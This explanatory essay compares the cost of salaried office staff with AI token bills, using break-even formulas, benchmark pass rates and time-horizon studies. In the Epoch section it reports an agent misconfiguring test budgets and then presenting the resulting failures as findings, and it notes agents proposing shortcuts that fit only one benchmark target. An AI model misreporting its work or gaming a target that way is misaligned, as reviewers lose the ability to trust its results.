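# Replacing Salaries with AI Token Spending in White-Collar Firms

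## Salaries, tokens and the ways headcount falls

Firms have usually hired salaried staff to do office work, but they can now use AI models for some of it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that can answer customer complaints, summarise contracts or repair software, and they charge by the amount of text the models process. Some firms have moved money from payroll to AI bills, hoping to get the same work for less. Others have paid for both, or have cut staff for reasons that had little to do with AI.

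### Tokens, inference and agents

A token is the unit in which suppliers measure text, about a short word or part of one. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for OpenAI's coding tool. Software turns the user's prompt into numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model computes output tokens from these input tokens, and software turns the output tokens back into text. Suppliers charge for both input and output tokens, and more for output. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the model, one of the strongest on sale in late 2026.

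In an ordinary chat, the model runs about once per message. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, runs once for every step. Each run produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. The surrounding software carries out any request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The prompt therefore gets longer at every step, and the model processes all of it each time.

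Total input grows faster than the number of model runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000. The total input over N runs is N × P + d × N(N − 1)/2, where P is the length of the opening prompt and d is the addition per step. With 50 runs, that makes 2.95 million tokens, although the text never grows beyond 108,000. With 17 runs, it makes about 440,000, so roughly tripling the runs multiplies the tokens by almost seven.

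*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) followed a coding agent through one software repair that took 50 model runs and 2.70 million tokens. When the agent had to plan its change on a diagram of the program first, the same repair took 17 runs and 0.53 million tokens. Across a benchmark of real software problems, the unmodified agent used an average of 3.7 million tokens per problem.

Most of that is repetition, and suppliers discount it heavily. A cache stores the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed since the last run, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, a fortieth of the normal input price. In the experiment by Sepidband and colleagues, 98% of the tokens were reread from the cache. At Fable 5.2 prices, 3.7 million tokens with that share cached would cost between about $1.30 and $3.70, depending on how much of the remainder was output.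 Billed entirely as fresh input, they would cost about $30. The experiment used a smaller and cheaper model, so these figures only illustrate the discount. Bolin explains that the cache works only if the start of the new prompt matches the old one exactly, so changing the agent's set of tools halfway through a job is enough to lose the saving.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each, and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a task as a conversation about code with several exchanges did. The ratio has probably changed, since most of those models date from 2025. Sepidband and colleagues found the same cause, repeated input, in newer tests.

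### How the two costs behave

A salary buys a person's time, and the firm owes it in slow weeks as well as busy ones. According to the US Department of Labor, an employer may not dock the pay of salaried staff who are exempt from overtime for lack of work, so long as they were ready to work. One exception is a full week in which they do no work. Salaries don't rise with the workload either. If customers send twice as many emails in March, the salary for March stays the same and the emails pile up.

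A token bill is what a firm pays for inference, whether the supplier charges per token, per conversation or per resolved case. The bill rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests, and the technology sets no upper limit. An employee can work only so many hours, but a firm can run many copies of an agent all night. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand helper agents on one job, and each of them uses its own tokens. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) collects press reports of the resulting bills, including one employee who spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month. A firm that wants a ceiling has to set one itself, for instance a monthly limit per employee.

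Firms used to buy most office software on fixed licences, which cost the same for occasional and constant users. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, reports that pricing by use has replaced such licences for AI and pushed company spending up. Lower prices per token have not prevented this. Anthropic cut its price by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, yet Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*, found that firms' bills were well above what they had expected, probably because firms use far more tokens than before.

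Managers cannot reliably budget for tokens based on the hours a person would need. Bai and colleagues found that token use only loosely matched experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. When the same model repeated a problem, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were too low.

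The firm also pays when the agent fails. The models in that study generally used more tokens on the problems that none of them solved than on those that all of them solved, since they went on searching and rereading without getting anywhere. So the price of one attempt is the wrong number to compare with a wage. What matters is the success rate, the share of attempts that pass review and can be used, and the cost per accepted result: all spending on the agent, including failed attempts and human review, divided by the results the firm could use. (The next section turns these into break-even formulas.)

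Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. This is weak evidence about firms such as insurers and law firms, because his team does deep-learning research and its bill probably includes training models, which those firms don't do, as well as using them. In the same article, Amos Bar-Joseph, the chief executive of Swan AI, boasted of "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". He was describing growth without new hires, in which token spending replaces salaries the firm would otherwise have added.

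### From a salary to a loaded cost

The salary is also the wrong number on the human side, because it leaves out much of what an employee costs. The loaded cost is the salary plus payroll taxes, benefits, equipment, office space and management. For the taxes and benefits there are good official data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) put the average cost of private-sector office and administrative support staff in March 2026 at $36.42 per hour worked:

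| Component | Dollars per hour worked |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 25.00 |
| Paid leave | 2.77 |
| Overtime, bonuses and other supplements | 1.06 |
| Insurance, mostly health | 3.98 |
| Retirement and savings | 1.04 |
| Legally required benefits, such as Social Security | 2.56 |
| Total | 36.42 |

(The components add up to a cent less because of rounding.)

An employee costs the employer about 1.31 times their annual salary. The Bureau reports costs per hour worked and classes paid leave as a benefit, but an annual salary already covers holidays and sick leave. The salary therefore corresponds to the first two rows together, $27.77, and the multiplier is 36.42 / 27.77. Dividing 36.42 by 25.00 would give about 1.46, because it counts paid leave twice. An office worker on $50,000 a year costs the employer about $65,600.

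The multiplier varies little between groups. It is also 1.31 for all full-time private-sector workers in the Bureau's June 2026 figures, and 1.28 for managers and professionals. But $65,600 is a minimum, because the Bureau does not count equipment, office space or the time of the employee's manager, which a firm has to estimate for itself. The insurance figure is also an average that includes people without a health plan, so a full-time employee who has one will usually cost more.

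This office worker costs about $5,500 a month, less than some firms now spend on tokens per employee. Landymore cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which the heaviest-spending businesses averaged around $7,500 per employee per month, on top of salaries.

### Tasks, jobs and headcount

Agents take over tasks, and firms employ people in jobs, which are bundles of tasks. Headcount is the number of people on a firm's own payroll, excluding contractors and suppliers' staff.

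If ten people in a department each spend 30% of the week answering routine questions and an agent takes over all of those questions, the agent does the work of three full-time equivalents. No job has disappeared, though, because each of the ten still has 70% of a week's work. The firm can keep all ten and give them something else to do, or it can regroup the remaining work into seven jobs and let three people go. In the first case, the token bill is added to an unchanged payroll. In the second, the firm saves three salaries, less the separation cost, which is what a firm pays or loses by dismissing someone.

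When a company reports that its agent does the work of several hundred full-time staff, it is describing an amount of work, not the number of people who left, which could be zero. Displacement, a fall in the paid work available to people because agents now do it, can also happen without dismissals if the firm would otherwise have hired.

### Five ways to employ fewer people

A firm can reduce the number of people who work for it in several ways, and only some of them change its headcount.

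| Route | What the firm does | Its own headcount | Trace in US job figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Dismisses people | Falls quickly | Layoffs and discharges |
| Attrition | Does not replace people who leave | Falls slowly | Quits and retirements without matching hires |
| Unfilled vacancies | Withdraws posts it had meant to fill | Stays level, below plan | Fewer job openings and hires |
| Fewer contractors | Ends or does not renew their contracts | No change | Depends on who employs them, if anyone |
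| Smaller supplier contracts | Buys less work from an outside company | No change | Layoffs or fewer hires at the supplier |

The categories in the last column come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026), which separates quits, where the employee generally chooses to go, from layoffs and discharges, where the employer decides. Attrition involves a decision by each side, since the employee chooses to leave and the employer chooses not to hire a replacement. Layoff counts don't include it, but it can still be large. A firm of 1,000 people that loses 10% of them in a year and replaces half shrinks to 950 without dismissing anyone.

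Unfilled vacancies are even harder to spot from outside, because nobody leaves and the headcount does not change. Evidence has to come from hiring plans, job advertisements or a comparison with similar firms that kept hiring. Applicants lose out, and they have no way of knowing that the post existed.

Job losses at contractors and suppliers do not appear in the firm's own headcount. If a bank pays an outsourcing company for 500 call-centre staff and an AI agent then takes over half the calls, the bank's headcount does not change, but the supplier may need 250 fewer people. Conversely, a firm that outsources a department reports a sharp drop in headcount even though people, perhaps the same ones, still do the work.

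### Three events behind one announcement

If a company with 1,000 office workers announces 100 job cuts and mentions AI in the press release, at least three different things may have happened.

Agents may have taken over the work. For example, the 100 people used to process claims, and agents now do so to a standard the company accepts. This is displacement, and the evidence for it is a record of how many claims the agents handle and a claims department that copes without the people who left.

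The company may instead have cut payroll to pay for AI, because it has committed to a large token bill or to building data centres and needs the money. AI is a cause of these cuts, since the 100 people would have stayed without the spending, but no agent does their work. Their colleagues absorb it, or the company stops doing it. Evidence for this would be AI spending rising in the accounts as payroll falls, and the cuts may fall on departments that hardly use agents.

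AI may also be only the stated reason for the cuts. The company may have hired too many people in a boom, or its sales may be weak, and it would have cut the 100 jobs without AI. Executives have a motive to cite AI because investors tend to prefer efficiency to falling demand as an explanation.

The cases differ in whether agents now do the work and whether the cuts would have happened without AI. A single announcement can include all three kinds of cut. If a company cuts 100 jobs, for example, agents might have replaced 20 people, another 30 might have been cut to fund data centres, and the other 50 because of weak sales. An outsider who has only the press release cannot work out these shares, and the company may not have worked them out either.

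## How a firm compares a salary with a token bill

Agents take over tasks, so a firm has to compare an agent with an employee task by task before it can work out how many salaries the saved work adds up to. Each comparison needs four numbers, and in much office work the price of tokens is probably not the largest.

### The break-even condition

Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the token cost of one attempt by an agent, r the cost of reviewing that attempt, and p the success rate. When an attempt fails review, a person does the task from scratch. The firm pays a + r every time, and it also pays h in the share of cases that fail, 1 − p. A task then costs on average

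a + r + (1 − p) × h

Without the agent it costs h. The agent saves money only if the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

a + r < p × h

An attempt and its review must together cost less than the human work that the agent's successes replace.

Suppose h is $60, or about an hour and forty minutes of work at the average office staff cost of $36.42 an hour. An attempt costs $4 in tokens, a review takes about twenty-five minutes and costs $15, and 60% of attempts pass. The firm spends $19 per task and avoids an average of $36 of human work, so the average cost of a task falls from $60 to $43.

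Now suppose the output is harder to check, so that a review costs $30, and only half the attempts pass. The firm spends $34 per task to avoid an average of $30 of work, and the average cost rises to $64. Even with free tokens the firm would save nothing, because the review alone costs as much as the work it avoids. If a quicker way of checking cut the review to $15, the firm would save $11 on each task.

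Dividing both sides of the condition by p gives (a + r) / p < h. The left side is the cost per accepted result, about $32 in the first case and $68 in the second. It is also what the firm would pay on average if it discarded failures and reran the agent until an attempt passed. The same inequality therefore shows whether retrying costs less than paying a person, as long as each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first.

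Many failed attempts are still worth something. If a person can repair a failed draft at cost f, the firm saves money when a + r + (1 − p) × f < h. In the losing case above, a repair cost of $35 lowers the average cost to $51.50, which makes the agent cheaper than the person. The firm therefore needs to know how often the agent produces a bad draft and how long its staff take to fix one.

### Set-up costs and missed errors

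Before the first task, somebody has to connect the agent to the firm's systems, write its instructions and test it on old cases. If this costs F and the firm runs n tasks, each task carries F / n. Reviewers also miss things. Let e be the expected loss from errors that get through, meaning their frequency times the damage, less the loss that employees' own mistakes would have caused. The condition becomes

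a + r + F / n + e < p × h

The first case above saved $17 per task, so a set-up cost of $34,000 pays for itself after 2,000 tasks. A firm with 200 such tasks a year would take ten years to recover it. If one task in a hundred contains a missed error that costs $500, e is $5, the saving drops to $12, and the firm needs about 2,830 tasks to break even. Three such errors in a hundred tasks would cut the saving to $2 per task, and four would turn it into a $3 loss.

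The firm can spend less on review (r) if it accepts more errors (e). Cutting the review from twenty-five minutes to five saves $12 per task, which is worthwhile only if the extra errors cost less than that. They probably cost less in a summary that one colleague will read, but may cost more in a letter refusing an insurance claim.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, give a more general version of this comparison. Moving a task from a person to an AI agent lowers the firm's cost if and only if

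C′ + λR′ < C + λR

C is the cost of the person and C′ is the cost of the AI agent. R and R′ are their respective risks, and λ converts risk into money. The human risks include mistakes, absence and staff turnover. The AI risk is a weighted sum of unreliable output, legal exposure and damage to reputation, with weights that vary by industry. C′ includes a fixed cost spread over the number of deployments, like F / n here.

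In the model, total cost is the sum of each worker's cost times the share of the task that worker does, where a worker is a person or an AI. Moving a share δ from one worker to another therefore changes the total by δ times the difference in their costs. If moving a small share saves money, moving all of it saves the most, so the firm gives the whole task to whichever worker is cheapest. People and AI share a task only if their costs tie or the firm insists on a minimum human share, although a firm can still give some tasks to people and others to agents.

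Banerjee and colleagues need no further assumptions for that inequality. They add three to work out how it shifts with skill, scale and seniority:

- Extra capability raises the cost of an AI agent no faster than extra skill raises a person's pay.
- The fixed cost per deployment shrinks towards zero as deployments multiply, which leaves an operating cost that does not depend on capability.
- The cost of coordinating work up the hierarchy grows no faster for AI than for people.

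These assumptions imply a skill level above which a person costs more than a given agent. The result holds the agent's capability fixed, so it matters only where the same agent can do the more skilled person's work. The second assumption fits software that a firm builds once and reuses better than it fits metered models, where a stronger model usually costs more to run. The paper's model also has no success rate, so C′ has to be the cost of a finished, acceptable task. The paper offers no measurements for any of the risk terms, which are all inputs. In practice the inequality works as a checklist that includes legal exposure and reputation, which a comparison of wages with token prices would miss.

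### Longer tasks

The success rate depends heavily on how long the task would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon describes the task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

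A simple model shows what this does to costs. Assume that success halves with every T hours of work, so that a task of L hours succeeds with probability 2^(−L/T). Let w be the hourly cost of a person and c the token cost of an attempt per hour of human work. One attempt costs c × L, and the agent needs on average 2^(L/T) attempts. Retrying is cheaper than a person when

c × L × 2^(L/T) < w × L

L cancels as a factor on both sides, and taking logarithms leaves

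L < T × log₂(w / c)

With w = $64, c = $4 and T = 5 hours, w / c is 16, its base-2 logarithm is 4, and the limit is 20 hours. At that length, one attempt in sixteen succeeds and each attempt costs $80, so a success costs $1,280 on average, the same as 20 hours of the person's time. A 40-hour task would need 256 attempts on average at $160 each, or about $41,000 for work that a person does for $2,560.

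| T | Cost of an attempt per human-hour | Longest task that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $4 | 20 hours |
| 5 hours | $2 | 25 hours |
| 10 hours | $4 | 40 hours |
| 5 hours | $4 plus $12 for review | 10 hours |

Halving the token price adds one to the logarithm, which raises the limit by only T hours, or five hours in this example. Doubling T doubles the limit. If the firm pays to review each attempt, the limit in this example falls by half, and halving the token price then adds only about one hour to it.

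The formula applies to work that the firm cannot split. If it can divide a twenty-hour job into four independent five-hour pieces, each piece succeeds half the time and so takes two $20 attempts on average. The whole job then costs $160 instead of $1,280. Somebody has to divide the work, check the pieces and fit them together, but for many jobs this is still much cheaper than retrying the whole job. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

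The assumption that attempts are independent is less reliable. On tasks that take experts between ninety minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at each task would solve 97% of them. With the pattern METR found, no number of retries would solve much more than two thirds. A firm does better to identify the tasks its agent always fails and stop assigning them to it.

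Success rates also don't follow the halving rule exactly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The halving rule would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, so the model became unreliable sooner than the rule predicts. On long tasks, the rule probably underestimates success. A curve of the type METR fits, drawn through the same two points, gives about 24% success at four times the 50% horizon, where halving gives 6%. That could make the break-even length much longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder for a model than going from three minutes to thirty,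 though both are tenfold increases.

T is also uncertain for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With w / c at 16, the break-even length would be between 21 and 264 hours. METR has since warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, because its test suite contained too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models did worse where the work needed judgement. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

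Office work resembles those open-ended tasks more than it resembles the original suite, which consists mostly of software, machine-learning and security problems with automatic checks. METR also measured human times with experts who had no background knowledge of the project. An employee who has handled the same accounts for six years needs less time than an expert new to the work, which lowers h and makes the agent harder to justify.

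### Why cheaper tokens can mean dearer tasks

The token cost of an attempt is the price per token times the number of tokens used, and suppliers announce only the price. After Anthropic's one-fifth price cut for Claude Fable 5.2, a firm whose agents use a quarter more tokens per task pays the same per task as before.

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median of competing models. The average task cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. A rival with the same token prices that generated the median number of tokens would have cost very roughly a quarter as much. Many of these benchmark questions and agent tests are harder than ordinary office tasks, so $26.54 is not an estimate of the cost of answering a customer's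 email.

Whether the more expensive model is worth using depends on the value of the task. Spending $26.54 on an attempt instead of $4 pays off only if the success rate rises by more than 22.54 / h, where h is the task's value in dollars. That is 38 percentage points on a $60 task and less than four on a $600 task. This is one reason Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2, although they rate the model as very capable.

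Anthropic gives similar advice about its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes its recommendation to use the smaller Opus 5.5 for most tasks, still smaller models for simple high-volume work, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still came out ahead on two tests in which a judge rates the finished work, so a more expensive model does not reliably have a higher p.

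Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 up to two and a half times as fast for double the token price. If that cut a 45-minute task to 18 minutes, a firm would spend an extra $26.54 on tokens to save a waiting employee 27 minutes, worth about $16 at the average cost of office staff. The faster mode would save money only if the employee cost more than about $59 an hour and had nothing else to do while waiting.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

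The formula for task length holds c, the token cost per hour of human work, fixed. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that c may be rising with each generation of models. If he is right, part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from higher token spending, and firms will have to wait longer than the horizons suggest before long tasks become worth automating.

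Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task exactly at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. He took his data from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent on tokens. The curve for human software engineers is close to a straight line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten.

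He drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart and marked where each agent's curve touched the cheapest line it reached, which he calls the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, after which a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Human labor cost about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Closer to their limits, Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. The agents fail half the time at these task lengths, so the cost per success is about double.

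Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but he cautions that the chart covers few models, that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date. If c ever reaches w, then log₂(w / c) is zero and retrying doesn't save money on tasks of any length.

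A reply to Ord reached the opposite conclusion from METR's records of individual runs. It took each model's successful runs on tasks close to that model's time horizon and divided the token cost by what a person would have cost. For models current in early 2026, the ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen from one generation to the next. Even with token spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost of each task, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

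The disagreement comes from the chart. To reach a given horizon on it, a model needs a budget per task large enough to cover its most expensive successes, many of which are on tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord divides this budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For GPT-5, successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. According to the reply, the method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, which varies too much between models for the results to reveal a trend.

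The reply is more convincing about the level of costs, because a firm pays for the runs it makes, not the budget it would have allowed. Its headline figure still makes agents look cheaper than they are, because it counts only successes, and Bai and colleagues found that agents tend to use more tokens on problems they fail. Adding the failures raised the ratio noticeably for OpenAI's older reasoning models but only a little for most others. The data are also thin. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models of 2025 had reached, which is a reason to be cautious about a trend in either direction.

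The dispute matters less to a firm than it seems. 3% of the $60 task is $1.80. If the true figure were five times higher, the tokens would cost $9, which is still less than the $15 review.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Pass rates don't show firms what happens when they keep spending. For work where people try to improve a number step by step, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human specialist achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the specialist is.

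METR tried this comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who spent about 140 hours on six improvements that gave a 9.8% speedup in total. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every entry and corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. The two methods suggested around 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the human cost includes failed attempts, as the agent's cost does.

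METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and gave each up to $10,000 over five days. The budget covered both tokens and computing time for experiments, and the experiments used 70–90% of it in most runs. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizon is zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 reached about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer said he would accept roughly 70% of these two models' ideas, but most were small changes to settings. He would have rejected a few as shortcuts that worked only for this exact target.

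These figures depend strongly on the price of human work, which METR calls very uncertain. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would drop from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The dollar amounts are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Anthropic has since replaced both with stronger ones.

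The shape of the curves is more useful to a firm. The agents made quick gains on small budgets and then leveled off, because they could find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run does not double the gain if the first has already found those improvements. The firm should also switch from the agent to people before it has spent the whole expenditure horizon, at the point where the next dollar buys as much from either. At the horizon, the agent has achieved the same total as a person would have, but its last dollars bought less. METR suggests measuring the agent's value by the money saved up to the switching point.

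People and agents can also work together, which a direct comparison of the two leaves out. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved would justify spending up to $540 more on tokens for the newer model on that task. Every participant had one of the two models, so the experiment doesn't measure what AI help is worth compared with none.

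### Pass rates on paid work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than the work firms pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields that professionals had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The index is therefore one of the closest available tests of p in the break-even condition, and the professional's fee supplies h. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of the projects. Of the failures, 45.6% were work below professional standard and a further 35.7% were incomplete or unusable files.

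Thirteen months later the picture had changed a great deal. In November 2026 Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gave a pass rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For an illustrative project with a fee of $500, the condition a + r < p × h sets these ceilings:

| Agent | Pass rate | Most the firm can spend on an attempt and its review |
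|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $12.50 |
| Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about $105 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about $206 |

In 2025 the ceiling would have paid for only a few minutes of a person's time. By late 2026 it could cover a sizeable token bill and an hour or two of checking. The ceiling assumes that the firm sends every kind of project to the agent, but a sensible firm would be selective. If an agent nearly always passes on some kinds of work and almost never on others, a firm that sends it only the work it does well will do much better than the average pass rate suggests.

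Pass-or-fail grading also ignores work that is partly correct. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that staff at their employer, the research group Epoch AI, regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it. Graded as pass or fail, p was close to zero, and the value of the agents depended entirely on f, the cost of repair.

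Some of the mistakes would also have taken a lot of staff time to find. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models, which a reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have missed. Hong and colleagues did partly hand over one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time. Hong (2026) reports a retest in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* in which none of six models, including these two, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is a single small organisation whose staff know AI well and set a high bar, so a firm with more routine work could expect to hand over more.

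### Saved hours and saved salaries

So far h has stood for money, but for salaried staff it stands for time, which the firm pays for whether or not the agent frees it. The firm therefore saves money only if it employs fewer people than it otherwise would.

In the earlier example, an agent takes over 30% of the work of each of ten people. The firm can remove three posts only if any of the remaining people can do any of the remaining work. If five of the ten handle French-speaking customers and five handle German-speaking ones, each group saves one and a half posts' worth of work but can give up only one post. If each of the ten works alone in a branch office that must stay open all week, the firm can't remove any posts.

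The table shows this in dollars for office workers with a loaded cost of $65,600 a year each and an agent assumed to cost $40,000 a year to run.

| How the work divides | Posts freed | Payroll saved | Saved after paying for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of ten | 3 | $196,800 | $156,800 |
| Two teams of five | 2 | $131,200 | $91,200 |
| Teams of four, three and three | 1 | $65,600 | $25,600 |
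| Ten separate posts | 0 | $0 | −$40,000 |

The agent does the same work in every row. Somebody on the team has to review its output, which further reduces the number of posts freed. If review takes a quarter of the time saved, the single team of ten frees 2.25 posts, or two whole posts.

The break-even condition can take account of this. Let s be the share of saved staff time that the firm turns into lower payroll, and assume that the same staff do the reviewing. Each task then saves p × h − r in staff time, and the firm gains cash only when

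a < s × (p × h − r)

When s = 1, this is the original condition. In the first example, where p × h was $36 and the review cost $15, the firm has to convert at least 19% of the saved time to cover the $4 of tokens. The two teams of five convert two thirds and gain $10 per task, while the ten branch offices convert none and lose $4 per task.

A firm can raise s by training people to cover for each other, merging teams or shortening its opening hours. Some obstacles are hard to remove. Many departments staff for their busiest hour, so an agent that saves time only in quiet periods doesn't let them cut any posts. The law or company rules require a second person to check some work, however little of it there is. Part-time contracts could in principle let a firm save half a post where it can't cut a whole one, if employees agree to them.

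Freed time is much easier to turn into cash savings when a firm is growing. If AI takes over 30% of a ten-person team's tasks, the team can handle about 43% more volume before the firm needs an eleventh person. A firm growing that fast saves the salaries it would have added, without moving anyone. A firm with flat volume has to shrink the team to save any cash. It can wait for people to leave, which may take years in a team with low turnover, or dismiss them and pay the separation cost.

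## Why a firm cannot resell an employee

A firm can recover part of a machine's price by selling it, but it has nothing to sell when it no longer needs an employee, because it only hired the person's time. Dismissing the employee ends the salary but usually costs money too, and the firm may not be able to rehire them if it turns out to need them after all. The break-even formulas leave out most of this, so they are better suited to a firm that has not hired anyone yet than to one that already has staff.

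### What an employment contract buys

The English economist Alfred Marshall began his account of wages in *Principles of Economics* by remarking that nobody brings up free people to work "on the same principles as a machine, a horse, or a slave". If anyone did, he wrote, the return on each worker would cover the cost of producing them, including wear and tear. Machines roughly work this way because their maker owns them and won't keep building them for less than they cost. Nobody owns a worker, so nobody can charge a price that covers the cost of producing one. Marshall still thought that earnings had much in common with interest on capital. Training, like a machine, costs money early and pays off over many years, but the worker owns the skill.

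Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, worked out what this means for an investor. (Inalienable means that the owner can't transfer it to anyone else.) An entrepreneur borrows money for a project that needs both equipment and the entrepreneur's own work. If the entrepreneur walks out, the investor can take the equipment and put it to another use, but can't make the entrepreneur work. This limits how much the entrepreneur can credibly promise to repay, so some profitable projects never get funding.

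In the 1991 draft, Hart and Moore describe a project that earns 10 in each period, with equipment that is worth nothing elsewhere. For one period, the entrepreneur can commit to paying the investor 8 and keeping 2, since the investor could otherwise seize the whole 10. The same deal fails over two periods because there are no new earnings to seize at the start of the second, so the entrepreneur can threaten to quit and bargain their share up to 5.

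An employer is in a similar position to this investor, usually without any equipment to fall back on. It can't hold an enforceable claim to an employee's work next year, so it can't sell one to another firm. No one would pay for such a claim anyway, because an office worker can usually resign after a short notice period and a rival that wants the person can hire them directly.

Professional sport comes close to an exception. Football clubs often pay a rival a large transfer fee to release a player early from his contract. They need the release because he has signed for several years and the rules of the sport stop other clubs from fielding him in the meantime. The buying club still has to agree wages with him, and he can refuse to move. Once his contract expires, the old club usually gets nothing. North American leagues come closer to resale, since a team can often trade a player's contract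 to another team without his consent. Both systems depend on long fixed-term contracts and a league that enforces them, and an insurer has neither for its claims handlers. Outsourcing firms charge customers for their employees' hours, but they can't sell the employees either.

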